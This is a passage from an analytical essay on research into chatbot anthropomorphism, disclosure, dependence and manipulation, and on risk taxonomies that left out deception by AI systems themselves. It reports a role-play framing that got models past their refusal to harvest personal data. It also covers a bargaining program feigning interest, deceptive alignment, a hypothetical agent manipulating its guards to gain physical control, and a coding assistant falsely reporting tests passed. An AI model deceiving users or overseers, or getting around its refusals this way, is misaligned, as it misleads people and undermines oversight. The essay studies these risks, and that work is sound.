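Weidinger and colleagues drew on experiments with older technology when they predicted misplaced trust and disclosure in 2021. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar (2012) varied whether a health website displayed a human-like agent and how interactive the site was. They reported evidence of "mindless" anthropomorphism, and their results had implications for how credible people found the site's information.

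This finding came from a study of a website, although Weidinger and colleagues described it as a finding about chatbots. It also concerns attitudes rather than behavior, since a visitor who finds a page about back pain credible may still ask her doctor. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe mixed findings on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism explains people's social responses to technology.

Some of the evidence on disclosure comes from a 2019 study by Ischen and her colleagues, described in AIhub's *I am here to assist you today* (2021). They compared a human-like chatbot, a machine-like chatbot and a website, with about 230 participants. People disclosed more to the human-like chatbot than to the machine-like one, and followed its recommendation more. The team's statistical analysis suggested that people disclosed more because they saw the chatbot as more human and therefore worried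 less about privacy.

The website comparison casts doubt on this explanation, because participants perceived the website as no less human-like than the human-like chatbot, and the chatbot had no advantage over it. So the machine-like chatbot may simply have been off-putting. In a separate experiment, Ischen's team found that enjoyment, not perceived human-likeness, explained why a chatbot persuaded people better than a website did.

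DeepMind's researchers also cited Van den Broeck and colleagues (2019), who found that people accept more intrusiveness from chatbots they consider helpful and useful. This finding is about perceived competence, so people may tolerate more questions from a dull but useful chatbot than from a charming but unhelpful one.

All of these studies predate ChatGPT, so they were a reasonable basis for a prediction but could not show how people would respond to a chatbot that can discuss almost anything.

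### How human-like do chatbots seem?

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models from 2024 showed 14 human-like behaviours. These fell into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as showing empathy.

Another language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of the four models. Each conversation started with a message that invited a human-like reply, such as a question about what the chatbot enjoyed as a child. For 13 of the behaviours, three further models judged every reply, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present when at least two of the three said it was. They detected the remaining behaviour, saying "I" or "me", by counting words.

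The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common group of behaviours, and each model validated the user's feelings or used the first person in more than half of its messages. Validation can be harmless kindness, but it can also become sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users are also most likely to be lonely or upset.

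For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This is a good reason to test whole conversations, but it does not mean that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. A rare behaviour that was equally likely in every reply would first appear after the opening reply in about 80 per cent of the five-turn conversations containing it, because four of the five replies come later. A human-like reply did make another one more likely in the next turn, which is better evidence that the behaviour builds on itself.

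The researchers then checked their measure with 1,101 people, who each talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to behave in human-like ways often, and the other rarely. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The second score is still above the midpoint, so a chatbot may still seem fairly human after a company removes most of its human-like wording. The experiment measured only perception, not whether people trusted the more human-like version more.

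In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, almost 68 per cent of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious.

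The second figure probably overstates people's belief that the chatbot was conscious. When asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent of participants mentioned consciousness, while about 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22 per cent mentioned the speed of the replies. A person who ticks "conscious" on a form may mean little more than that the chatbot kept up with the conversation.

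These results justify calling anthropomorphism itself "observed", DeepMind's label for risks that researchers had already found in language models. But the risk DeepMind described was that anthropomorphism would lead to overreliance or unsafe use.

### Does a more human-like chatbot win more trust?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested part of that step in a second experiment, with 400 people each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which combined a more or less human-like design with high or low sociability. The human-like design included a name such as Alex, a picture of a person, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds. Sociability included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

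On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher than the least human-like one. The combined features had a statistically significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract reports that they worked across all the countries.

To measure trust, the researchers used a trust game, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real incentives. They reported the difference between versions as an effect size:

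d = (average in one group − average in the other group) ÷ standard deviation

The difference in trust between the most and least human-like versions was a *d* of 0.002, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. Further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 in either direction, which is evidence of little or no average effect. Engagement, which the researchers measured from the chat logs, rose, with a *d* of 0.25. People wrote more to the friendlier chatbot, and it wrote more back.

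This is probably because people saw the chatbot as friendlier but no more capable. Their ratings of its competence and intelligence did not change significantly. That is consistent with what Van den Broeck and colleagues found about usefulness. It also weakens DeepMind's account, in which people who notice human-like language then infer empathy, sound reasoning and other abilities.

The trust game uses the points people give a chatbot to test whether they expect it to treat them well, but overreliance depends mainly on whether they believe it is knowledgeable. Someone might give a chatbot few points and still accept its advice on antibiotics. The conversations were also short and trivial, and the researchers warn that people seeking medical or financial advice, or emotional support in a crisis, might respond differently.

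Some evidence points in the other direction. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users thought human-like systems were more accurate, and another suggesting that a model's expressions of confidence or doubt may lead to overreliance. These results may be compatible with the trust game, because some human-like cues, such as "I'm certain of it", are also claims about accuracy, while others, such as a smiling emoji, are not. Testers should probably look at the two kinds of cue separately.

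Results also differed between countries, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, the human-like features raised self-reported trust, engagement and the sense that the chatbot was a friend. In Japan, people who talked to the version with a human-like design but little sociability reported less trust and less desire to use it again. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each version was tested on about 100 people per country and the study made many comparisons. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the differences as exploratory.

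Earlier research gives some reason to expect cultural differences. Freire and colleagues discuss a study in which participants judged scenes of people interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects or places can have a spirit) were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. A single score for "human-likeness" could easily hide this difference.

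The same review groups its 21 concerns about anthropomorphism under five headings: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. They cover much more than DeepMind's single risk of overreliance. But Freire and colleagues present the review as a narrative review, not a systematic survey, so including a concern is not evidence that it is common.

On this evidence, overreliance caused by anthropomorphism should keep the label "anticipated". To show that anthropomorphism causes overreliance, researchers would need to find that people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a plain one.

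### What can a chatbot get people to disclose?

The evidence on disclosure is stronger because researchers have counted what people actually revealed. Questionnaires can only suggest what people might reveal, and people don't always predict this well. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, for example, a human-like conversational style increased how much people said they would disclose, especially when the chatbot's appearance matched its style.

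Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial with 502 people. They built 12 chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions:

- A benign chatbot had only a standard instruction to chat with users.
- A direct chatbot asked openly for personal information at every turn.
- A "user-benefits" chatbot answered the user's question and then asked for information.
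- A "reciprocal" chatbot also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models declined to collect personal information when the researchers asked them directly, but did so when the researchers told them to play a role, such as a detective building a profile. This required no special access or technical skill.

All three malicious designs collected significantly more personal information than the benign one, and more than 90 per cent of the people who talked to them disclosed something. The researchers also tested an ordinary form that offered a more personalised conversation in return for personal details. Only 24 per cent of people disclosed anything on the form. The comparison is a little unfair because a form makes its purpose obvious, but that difference is relevant to the risk, since a question that comes up naturally in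 conversation gives people less reason to stop and consider whether to answer.

The comparison with the benign chatbot also needs care, because that chatbot rarely asked for personal data in about 85 per cent of its conversations. Much of the difference therefore comes from people answering questions when a chatbot asks them, which is worrying but doesn't require any special trust.

In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal chatbot's strategy the most effective, but it collected less information than the direct and user-benefits versions. Its advantage was that people did not notice anything wrong. They trusted it as much as the benign chatbot and saw less risk to their privacy than with the other two malicious designs.

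Participants also lied less to the reciprocal chatbot. Of those who admitted giving false data, the researchers could confirm 40 by checking details against recruitment records or spotting obvious fakes. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. A fraudster might reasonably prefer a few true answers to a longer list that is partly false.

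People mostly disclosed fairly ordinary details, such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often revealed health conditions and income. *Power of Words* (2025) reports an experiment that targeted specific items, including authenticating information, which can help to prove a person's identity. Chatbots using manipulative strategies drew out some personal information in 97.3 per cent of conversations, compared with 54.8 per cent for a stealthy chatbot without them. People gave up authenticating information an average of 0.36 times each. They did so in messages of about 30 characters, while the chatbot's replies ran to more than 300.

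The baseline chatbot in that experiment was also stealthy, so the gap is better evidence that manner matters than the gap between Zhan's malicious and benign versions is. But neither experiment tested human-likeness by itself, so a promise of confidentiality might work just as well from a chatbot with no name or personality.

People also disclose a lot to ordinary chatbots that aren't designed to extract personal information. Zhan and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which users had shared private medical records and payslips.

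The risk of exploiting users' trust to obtain private information, from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, should now be labelled "observed", at least for the disclosure itself. The experiments did not cover the harms that might follow, such as fraud or surveillance. Some of the evidence also belongs partly under malicious use, because the researchers were imitating attackers, but this does not apply to the payslips.

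### Do people become dependent?

People come back to chatbots because of the benefits, so any account of dependence has to start with them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, cites earlier work in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu and colleagues mention documented cases in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to.

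There is also evidence of harm. The OpenAI and MIT researchers cite work on users of the companion app Replika, whose emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. A user might feel guilty, for example, about leaving the chatbot alone over a weekend. This sense of duty can damage users' mental health, and it differs from the dependence most people would imagine, in which a lonely person needs comfort.

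One trial followed people over an extended period and measured four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on AI, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Measuring these separately makes sense because a man could feel less lonely after a month with a chatbot, see his friends as often as before, and still be unable to sleep until he has talked to it.

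The researchers also argue that heavy use alone cannot explain the effects on users. A novelist may spend six hours a day working on her plot with a chatbot and be content, while someone else depends on 20 minutes every night. Measuring dependence by hours of use, which companies can easily count, would flag the novelist and miss the other user.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies of chatbot use, even in randomised trials. Researchers can assign people at random to a kind of chatbot, but those people still choose how much to talk to it and what to say. If the heaviest users are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to half an hour a day.

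Experiments with a single conversation cannot show whether people become dependent on a chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like features increased engagement, but this meant that people wrote longer messages for a few minutes. Companies might still keep adding such features, because 76 per cent of people in the first study said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used.

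The most serious reports are individual cases. Xu and colleagues refer to a lawsuit after the death of a young user who was intensely attached to a companion chatbot. A lawsuit is an allegation, and one case cannot show how common such harm is. But researchers could never ethically produce such an outcome in an experiment, so case records may be the only evidence of the gravest harms.

Xu and colleagues also use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for a weakness that a well-meant response creates or makes worse. A chatbot might relieve someone's loneliness each evening while replacing the friendships that would have relieved it for longer. Studies of short-term use could then find a benefit and studies of long-term use a harm, and both could be right.

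Emotional dependence merits the label "observed" because researchers have documented it among users of a real product. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy had no separate heading for it. It is still unclear how often it happens and how much the chatbot's design contributes. The evidence covers only emotional dependence, not the loss of skills.

### Can chatbots manipulate people?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large Google DeepMind study of influence, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and sound reasons. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

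Each experiment concerned public policy, investment or health supplements. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three ways of learning more:

1. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side.
2. Some talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of persuading them, which the researchers had told not to deceive them or invent false information.
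3. Some talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Finally, participants could act on their view by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or putting part of a small bonus payment towards a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

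The table gives the statistically significant differences. "Plain" means the chatbot with only a hidden goal, and "manipulative" means the one with explicit instructions.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards; manipulative did best | Plain did worse than the cards |
| View changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Manipulative beat plain and the cards |
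| Petition or request for advice | Both beat the cards | None | None |
| Use of bonus money | None | Both beat the cards | None |

The chatbots clearly influenced what people said about policy and investment, and sometimes what they did. The effects on health were much weaker. Reading cards strengthened people's existing views more than talking to the plain chatbot did, and neither chatbot significantly affected what people did. A company that tested its model only on investment advice would therefore misjudge its influence on health decisions. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so tests run elsewhere may not predict a model's influence there.

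Manipulation may not have been what made the chatbots persuasive. The researchers used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3 per cent of the manipulative chatbot's replies and 8.8 per cent of the plain chatbot's, but the manipulative chatbot was not significantly more persuasive on policy.

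This suggests that ordinary argument, or simply the experience of a conversation, accounted for most of the persuasion on policy. Akbulut and colleagues cite two sets of findings that support this. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the amount of factual information in a chatbot's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. In research by Lin and colleagues (2025), chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. But an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, so the effect of personalisation is still unsettled.

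DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy included the risk that chatbots learn to trigger cognitive biases. These results suggest that a chatbot may be able to influence people without doing this. A long list of true facts in favour of a policy, with none against it, can also mislead a voter, and a tester looking for appeals to guilt or false urgency would miss it.

The study used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for real harm, which the researchers say would be unethical to cause in an experiment. It counted any change in the direction the chatbot encouraged, even if the change benefited the participant. For example, a participant persuaded to choose the steadier of two investment funds might have been better off. The sums were also small. American participants in the investment task had one dollar to invest or keep.

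The risk of nudging, deception and manipulation in the 2022 taxonomy is now "observed" in the sense that a language model produced manipulative replies when told to, and produced some when given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. People in the experiments also changed their minds and sometimes acted differently. But the researchers gave the model its goal in every case, so the experiments provide no evidence that chatbots manipulate people without being given a goal.

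Whether this counts as an observed harm depends on what people think is wrong with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm, even when it fails, because it doesn't respect a person's ability to decide for herself. By that standard, a chatbot that tries to frighten a voter has already wronged her, and the experiments recorded many such attempts. But Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Under that rule, a voter who ignored the chatbot and voted as she had intended would have no grounds for complaint.

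## Did the taxonomies exclude deception by the system itself?

None of these taxonomies lists deception by an AI system as an omission. DeepMind discussed it briefly in 2021 and 2022. NIST included it in the April 2024 draft of its profile and removed it from the final version in July.

In the manipulation experiments described above, researchers gave the chatbot a goal of persuading people, and sometimes told it to use manipulative techniques. A system might also mislead people when nobody has told it to, through goal-directed deception, in which it causes a false belief because that belief serves an objective it pursues. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to sell extended warranties by rewarding it for each sale. The chatbot begins telling customers that most washing machines fail in their third year. This is untrue, and nobody at the shop wanted the chatbot to say it, but the training encouraged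 the claim because customers who hear it buy more warranties.

### What the authors ruled out

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities "several years in the future", such as capabilities that would require several large advances on the best models of the time. They also excluded risks that depend on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as AI far more capable than people. They referred readers to AI safety research for some of these longer-term risks. They called their taxonomy a starting point and expected to have missed risks that only time would reveal.

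Weidinger and colleagues limited the 2022 version more strictly, to risks "appearing in current state of the art" language models. They referred readers elsewhere for superintelligence and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Taken literally, this limit would exclude every risk they labelled "anticipated", since they defined those risks as not yet observed. They presumably meant risks from the kind of model that already existed, whether or not the harm had occurred. On that reading, the warranty chatbot belongs in the taxonomy, because it requires only an existing model and a badly chosen reward.

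NIST limited its final profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base", and gave speculative risks from more advanced future systems as an example of what it had left out. A risk that needs no new capability may still lack evidence because nobody has looked for it, so NIST's rule could exclude risks that DeepMind's 2021 rule would not.

Shelby and colleagues had no rule about future systems, but they reviewed published research, so they could only report harms that researchers had already described. Their account of the five types of harm does not mention a system that deceives people. The closest harms it covers are emotional manipulation and misinformation, and they define misinformation as misleading information "whether or not there is intention to deceive".

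This gap exists because Shelby and colleagues sorted harms by what people suffer, whereas deception is something a system does. They mention Bandy's earlier scheme, which sorts the problematic behaviour of algorithms into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. The warranty chatbot would fit under distortion or exploitation there. In Shelby and colleagues' scheme, the customer's lost money could count as economic loss, a subtype of allocative harm, but the false claim that caused the loss would at best count as misinformation.

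| Document | What it leaves out | Where deception by the system appears |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Capabilities several years away; superintelligence | In the discussion of user trust and nudging |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | AGI safety and superintelligence | In the heading of an anticipated risk |
| Shelby and colleagues | Harms that research had not yet described | Not among the harms |
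| NIST (draft) | No comparable rule in its overview of risks | In the definition of human-AI configuration |
| NIST (final) | Risks without an evidence base | Only in part, under confabulation |

### What DeepMind's researchers wrote about deception

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that conversational agents "can learn to deceive or nudge their counterpart" to achieve an overarching objective. This describes goal-directed deception, though they didn't call it that. But the sentence appears among the examples for a risk that the overview describes as exploiting trust to obtain private information, so someone who read only the overview would miss it.

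The 2022 version adds a separate manipulation risk with deception in its heading, which makes the topic easier to find. Its wording is also more cautious, stating only that agents "may" learn to deceive. Both versions cite the same 2017 experiment as support, so the strength of DeepMind's claim depends largely on what that experiment found.

### How a bargaining program "learnt to deceive"

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate in English. Two players saw the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and had to agree on who would get which. Each player had private values for the objects, totaling 10 points. A hat might be worth four points to one player and nothing to the other. Some objects were worth something to both players, so they could not both score 10. If they recorded different deals, both scored zero.

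The researchers, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, developed the programs in stages:

1. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.
2. They trained a neural network to imitate these negotiations. Given the objects and one player's values, it learned to predict the words of the conversation and the final deal.
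3. They trained the network further by reinforcement learning. It negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitating network, and its score in each negotiation affected how likely it was to use the same words again.
4. They added a planning method, which they tried with and without the third stage. Before sending a message, the program drafted 10 candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and chose the candidate with the best expected score.

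The network trained to imitate people wrote fluently but compromised too readily, perhaps partly because those people earned 15 cents per negotiation and a bonus of only five cents for a maximum score.

In the third stage, the credit that a word received was, in simplified form,

credit = γ^(T − t) × (score − average score so far)

where *T* is the length of the conversation, *t* is the position of the word, and γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.95 in this experiment). Words from a negotiation with an above-average score became more likely, and those near the end received the most credit. The formula has no term for honesty, so a misleading hint that raised the score earned as much credit as a fair offer.

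The "deception" was feigned interest. The program sometimes asked for an object that was worth nothing to it, then later gave the object up as if compromising. For example, if the hats are worth eight points to the program and the balls are worth nothing, it can ask for both and then give up the balls. The other player thinks she has won a concession and lets it keep the hats.

This is a mild form of deception. The program did not need to say anything false, because asking for a ball is not a claim about what the ball is worth. But the request could still mislead the other player about how much the program valued the ball, and she might accept a worse deal as a result. That counts as goal-directed deception if the program made the request because it helped the score.

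Lewis and colleagues had some reason to think so. The people in their data were generally honest, so a network that only imitated them would rarely produce a deceptive message, even one that would score well. Some doubt remains, because a few of those people probably did bluff. The planning method also chose only among messages the network had drafted, so it could select a bluff but could not generate one.

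Their explanation of how the program did this is less convincing. They described deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another person's beliefs, and noted that children learn it fairly late. But the network predicted the other player's words, not her beliefs. It could have learned that asking for the balls early tends to end well, without representing what she thought about them.

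Tougher bargaining also did not clearly improve results against people. The program that combined reinforcement learning with planning averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 7.1 for the person. But it reached a deal in only 57 per cent of negotiations, compared with about 77 per cent for the imitating network. Including failed negotiations, it averaged 4.6 points, almost the same as the imitating network's 4.7. Because these scores reflect everything the program did, they do not show how much the feigned interest contributed.

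The researchers also told the human players that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to notice that this was untrue. The largest false belief in the experiment therefore came from the researchers, not the program. DeepMind's taxonomies cite the experiment only for the program's behaviour, although the players' mistake about whom they were talking to is closer to the taxonomies' main concern about interaction.

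In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues overstated the result when they took the experiment to show that some deceptive strategies were possible in "state-of-the-art models". The program was small even for its time, was trained on fewer than 6,000 short conversations, and had only bargained over books, hats and balls. By 2021, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of adjustable values and could write about almost anything. The experiment shows that rewarding a program for its score can produce misleading language, but not how often a general chatbot would do the same. The 2022 wording, that such programs could "in principle" learn these techniques, is a fairer summary.

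### The paper that addressed deception directly

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), written by another DeepMind team, made deceptive and manipulative language one of its main subjects nine months before the first taxonomy. Four of the paper's six authors, including Laura Weidinger, also worked on the taxonomies.

Kenton and colleagues defined a language agent as a machine learning system that can act only by producing text. They contrasted it with a delegate agent, which takes actions on a person's behalf, often physical ones, as a cleaning robot does. Most earlier safety research had assumed delegate agents, perhaps because a system that only talks seemed unable to do serious harm. Kenton and colleagues disagreed, partly because a sufficiently intelligent language agent might manipulate the people guarding it into giving it control of physical equipment.

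"Alignment of Language Agents" traces deceptive language to misspecification, a designer's mistake in setting up a system's task. The mistake can be in the training data, the reward or the training method, and it means that the designer builds something other than what they intended. The paper compares this to a familiar mistake in organisations, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". A shop makes the same mistake if it hopes for satisfied customers but rewards its warranty chatbot for sales.

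Kenton and colleagues described their subject as unintended harms that were the fault of the system's designers. DeepMind's taxonomies were less clear about who caused interaction harms.

They also discussed deceptive alignment, an idea from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A deceptively aligned model has a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, but behaves as though it shared theirs because this helps it achieve its own. Such a model would mislead the people who train and test it, whereas the warranty chatbot misleads customers. DeepMind's 2021 exclusion probably covers this form of deception, since it seemed to require far more capable models than those of the time. If so, Weidinger and colleagues excluded deception of developers but included deception of users, though they did not draw this distinction themselves.

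Kenton and colleagues left to other research two problems that the taxonomies covered: undue trust in systems that people could easily mistake for humans, and users' misunderstanding of a system's output. Weidinger and colleagues, in turn, referred readers to Kenton's paper for longer-term risks.

That reference gives a misleading impression of the paper, because Kenton and colleagues considered "current systems, and the risks we already face from them" as well as future ones. A product team with a shopping chatbot could reasonably have skipped it as a paper about the distant future. Weidinger and colleagues evidently did not think it was only about the long term, since elsewhere in the same report they cited it as earlier work on the risks of language models and in their discussion of harmful nudging.

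### Does deception require intent?

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose. A man who tells his friend that the five o'clock train leaves at six has deceived her if he knows the right time and wants her to miss it, but not if he misread the timetable.

A definition that requires intent captures this difference but is hard to apply to software. Kenton and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to express mathematically what it means for an AI agent to try to do something, and that it was unclear whether existing systems had intentions at all. They added that asking the system would not resolve this, because we would not know whether to believe its answer. This is especially true of deception, since a system that deceives people might also deceive them about its intentions.

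Another kind of definition counts a false belief as deception if the system causes it because the belief serves the system's objective, whether or not the system has anything like a human intention. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which Kenton and colleagues described, although they applied it to a system's incentives in general. People who take this stance treat a system as pursuing an objective if that predicts its behaviour well, without making any claim about what is happening inside it. Chess players do this when they say that a computer is after their queen.

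Under the loosest definition, deception depends only on the effect on the person. NIST's final definition of confabulation comes close to this, since it covers false content by which users "may be misled or deceived", whatever the cause.

| Case | If deception requires intent | If it requires an objective | If it requires only a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bargaining program feigns interest in a ball | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the other player is fooled |
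| The warranty chatbot exaggerates how often machines fail | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the customer believes it |
| A chatbot invents a court case in a legal summary | Probably not | Only if the invention served its objective | Yes, if the lawyer believes it |
| A dating site's chatbot denies being software, as instructed | Yes, by the company | Yes, if it pursues the company's aim | Yes, if the user believes it |

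A risk taxonomy should distinguish an error from a tactic because the remedies differ. Better training data might stop a chatbot from inventing court cases, but it would not stop the warranty chatbot from making false claims while those claims continued to earn rewards. A more capable model might find more convincing false claims. Kenton and colleagues similarly warned that a more capable agent may exploit loopholes more efficiently and leave people less time to intervene.

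The definition based on objectives is therefore the most useful for this purpose, but it requires a tester to know the system's objective, which may be unclear for a chatbot trained in several stages. If developers reward a chatbot for pleasing people, almost any welcome falsehood could count as deception, including praise for a bad poem. A tester could check whether the reward caused a falsehood by changing the reward and training the system again. If the shop rewarded its chatbot for warranties that customers were still happy with a year later, and the chatbot stopped giving the false failure rate, the old reward was probably the cause.

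### What NIST removed

NIST's April draft included both the cause and the behaviour that Kenton and colleagues had described. Its definition of human-AI configuration listed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems based on programming or anticipated human validation".

The last part of that phrase is obscure. "Programming" would cover the dating site that tells its chatbot to deny being software. "Anticipated human validation" most likely refers to behaviour that a system has learned because people approve of it, such as a coding assistant that claims to have tested a program because users give higher ratings to confident reports. "Obfuscating" widens the category to include concealment, so it would apply even if the assistant mentioned a failed test but buried it in a 20-page summary.

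In the draft, NIST explained that this might happen if developers or users accidentally set the wrong goals or rewards, so that a model did not operate as they intended. It cited one experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs, and the model continued to give them after the researchers applied standard safety techniques. This is evidence that deception can be hard to remove, but it is not evidence that models become deceptive without being taught. NIST also warned that malicious users could prompt a model to behave deceptively.

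By July, NIST had removed misspecified goals and deceptive behaviour from the definition and discussion of human-AI configuration. The problems left in the definition, such as over-reliance, are all human reactions. A customer who believed the warranty chatbot might have counted as a victim of its behaviour and the shop's choice of reward under the April wording, but the July wording covers her only as someone who relied on it too much.

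A little of the draft's material remains under confabulation. There, NIST calls three topics "emerging areas of study": how far language models can deceive people, how this happens, and the risk of someone deliberately prompting it. These resemble the draft's remarks on deceptive capabilities and malicious users. But NIST explains confabulation by the way models predict text, so the draft's link between deception and a badly chosen goal is missing.

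NIST also removed a reference to objectives from its account of confabulation. In April it wrote that systems present false content "to meet the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt", but in July it wrote only that they do so "in response to prompts". NIST may have decided to stop describing generative AI as pursuing objectives, though two deletions are weak evidence of that.

The rule about evidence is a more likely explanation for why NIST removed deception. NIST added the rule to the final version, immediately after a passage on unknown risks that also appears in the draft. If officials thought deception by AI systems was still mainly a concern about future models, the new rule would have given them a reason to cut it.

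But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. It kept the risk that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, while reporting research in which language models gave minimal assistance beyond what a search engine offers and acknowledging that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools. NIST could answer that even a small chance of such a serious attack matters, since its definition of risk combines likelihood with severity. However, the rule it stated was about evidence, and the draft had cited evidence for deception.

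NIST may also have wanted a tidier category, since a misspecified goal is not really an arrangement between a person and a system and can cause problems when no user is involved. That would justify moving the material to another category or giving it its own, but not losing most of it.

### Were the limits justified?

The first argument for the limits is that speculative risks lack evidence. A hospital deciding how to spend its testing budget can compare how often a system has given wrong doses with how often it has made other errors, but it has no similar way to rank a risk that nobody has measured. A list of every danger that someone could imagine from a future system would therefore be useless to the hospital.

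There is also a moral argument for concentrating on people whom AI systems have already harmed. Shelby and colleagues prioritised, where possible, harms that marginalised communities had described themselves. One work they quote reports that algorithms wrongly denied kidney transplants, mortgages and welfare benefits to people of colour. Someone refused a transplant has a stronger claim on researchers' time than the possible victims of a system that nobody has built.

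In its draft, NIST reported the objection that "hallucination" wrongly implies consciousness and intentional deceit, but its definition of human-AI configuration described AI systems as deceptive while also warning about anthropomorphization. NIST resolved this inconsistency by removing that description, but it could also have done so by defining deception by a system's objective.

But a taxonomy's categories influence what people look for. Shelby and colleagues acknowledged that their own taxonomy could limit practitioners' imagination and that, without continued critical reflection, it "can divert attention away from other possible harms". A company that uses NIST's final profile as a checklist has reason to ask whether customers trust its chatbot too much, but little reason to ask whether its sales target rewards the chatbot for misleading them.

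A rule that requires evidence can also perpetuate a gap, because organisations are less likely to test for a risk that the standard guide omits, and fewer tests mean less evidence for adding it later. NIST said future updates might include further risks, but the profile was still unchanged in May 2026. The problem with DeepMind's 2021 rule is different. Capabilities that were "several years in the future" then may be in products now.

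The argument about present victims is a good argument against spending a safety budget on superintelligence, but it does not justify leaving out simpler forms of deception. If a chatbot exaggerates a risk and a pensioner buys a worthless warranty as a result, she has lost money, and this can happen with existing technology.

DeepMind handled the uncertainty better than NIST. Weidinger and colleagues labelled the risk "anticipated", which let them include deception while telling readers that nobody had yet observed it in language models. NIST distinguishes in general terms between demonstrated risks and those that are "more speculative and therefore uncertain", but its final profile does not label individual risks this way. NIST could have kept deception in the profile and marked it as uncertain.

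## Can interaction harm be kept apart from deception by the system?

Interaction harm and deception by the system are easy to separate in principle, but real cases are often harder to classify. A patient who trusts an honest chatbot too much suffers an interaction harm without being deceived. A program that lies to a stranger to finish a task has tried to deceive him, even if he never trusted it. In less clear cases, it helps to ask who ends up with a false belief, what produced it, and whether training or the task rewarded producing it. The last question matters most if the definition of deception should depend on the system's objective, as argued in the previous section.

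### The GPT-4o update

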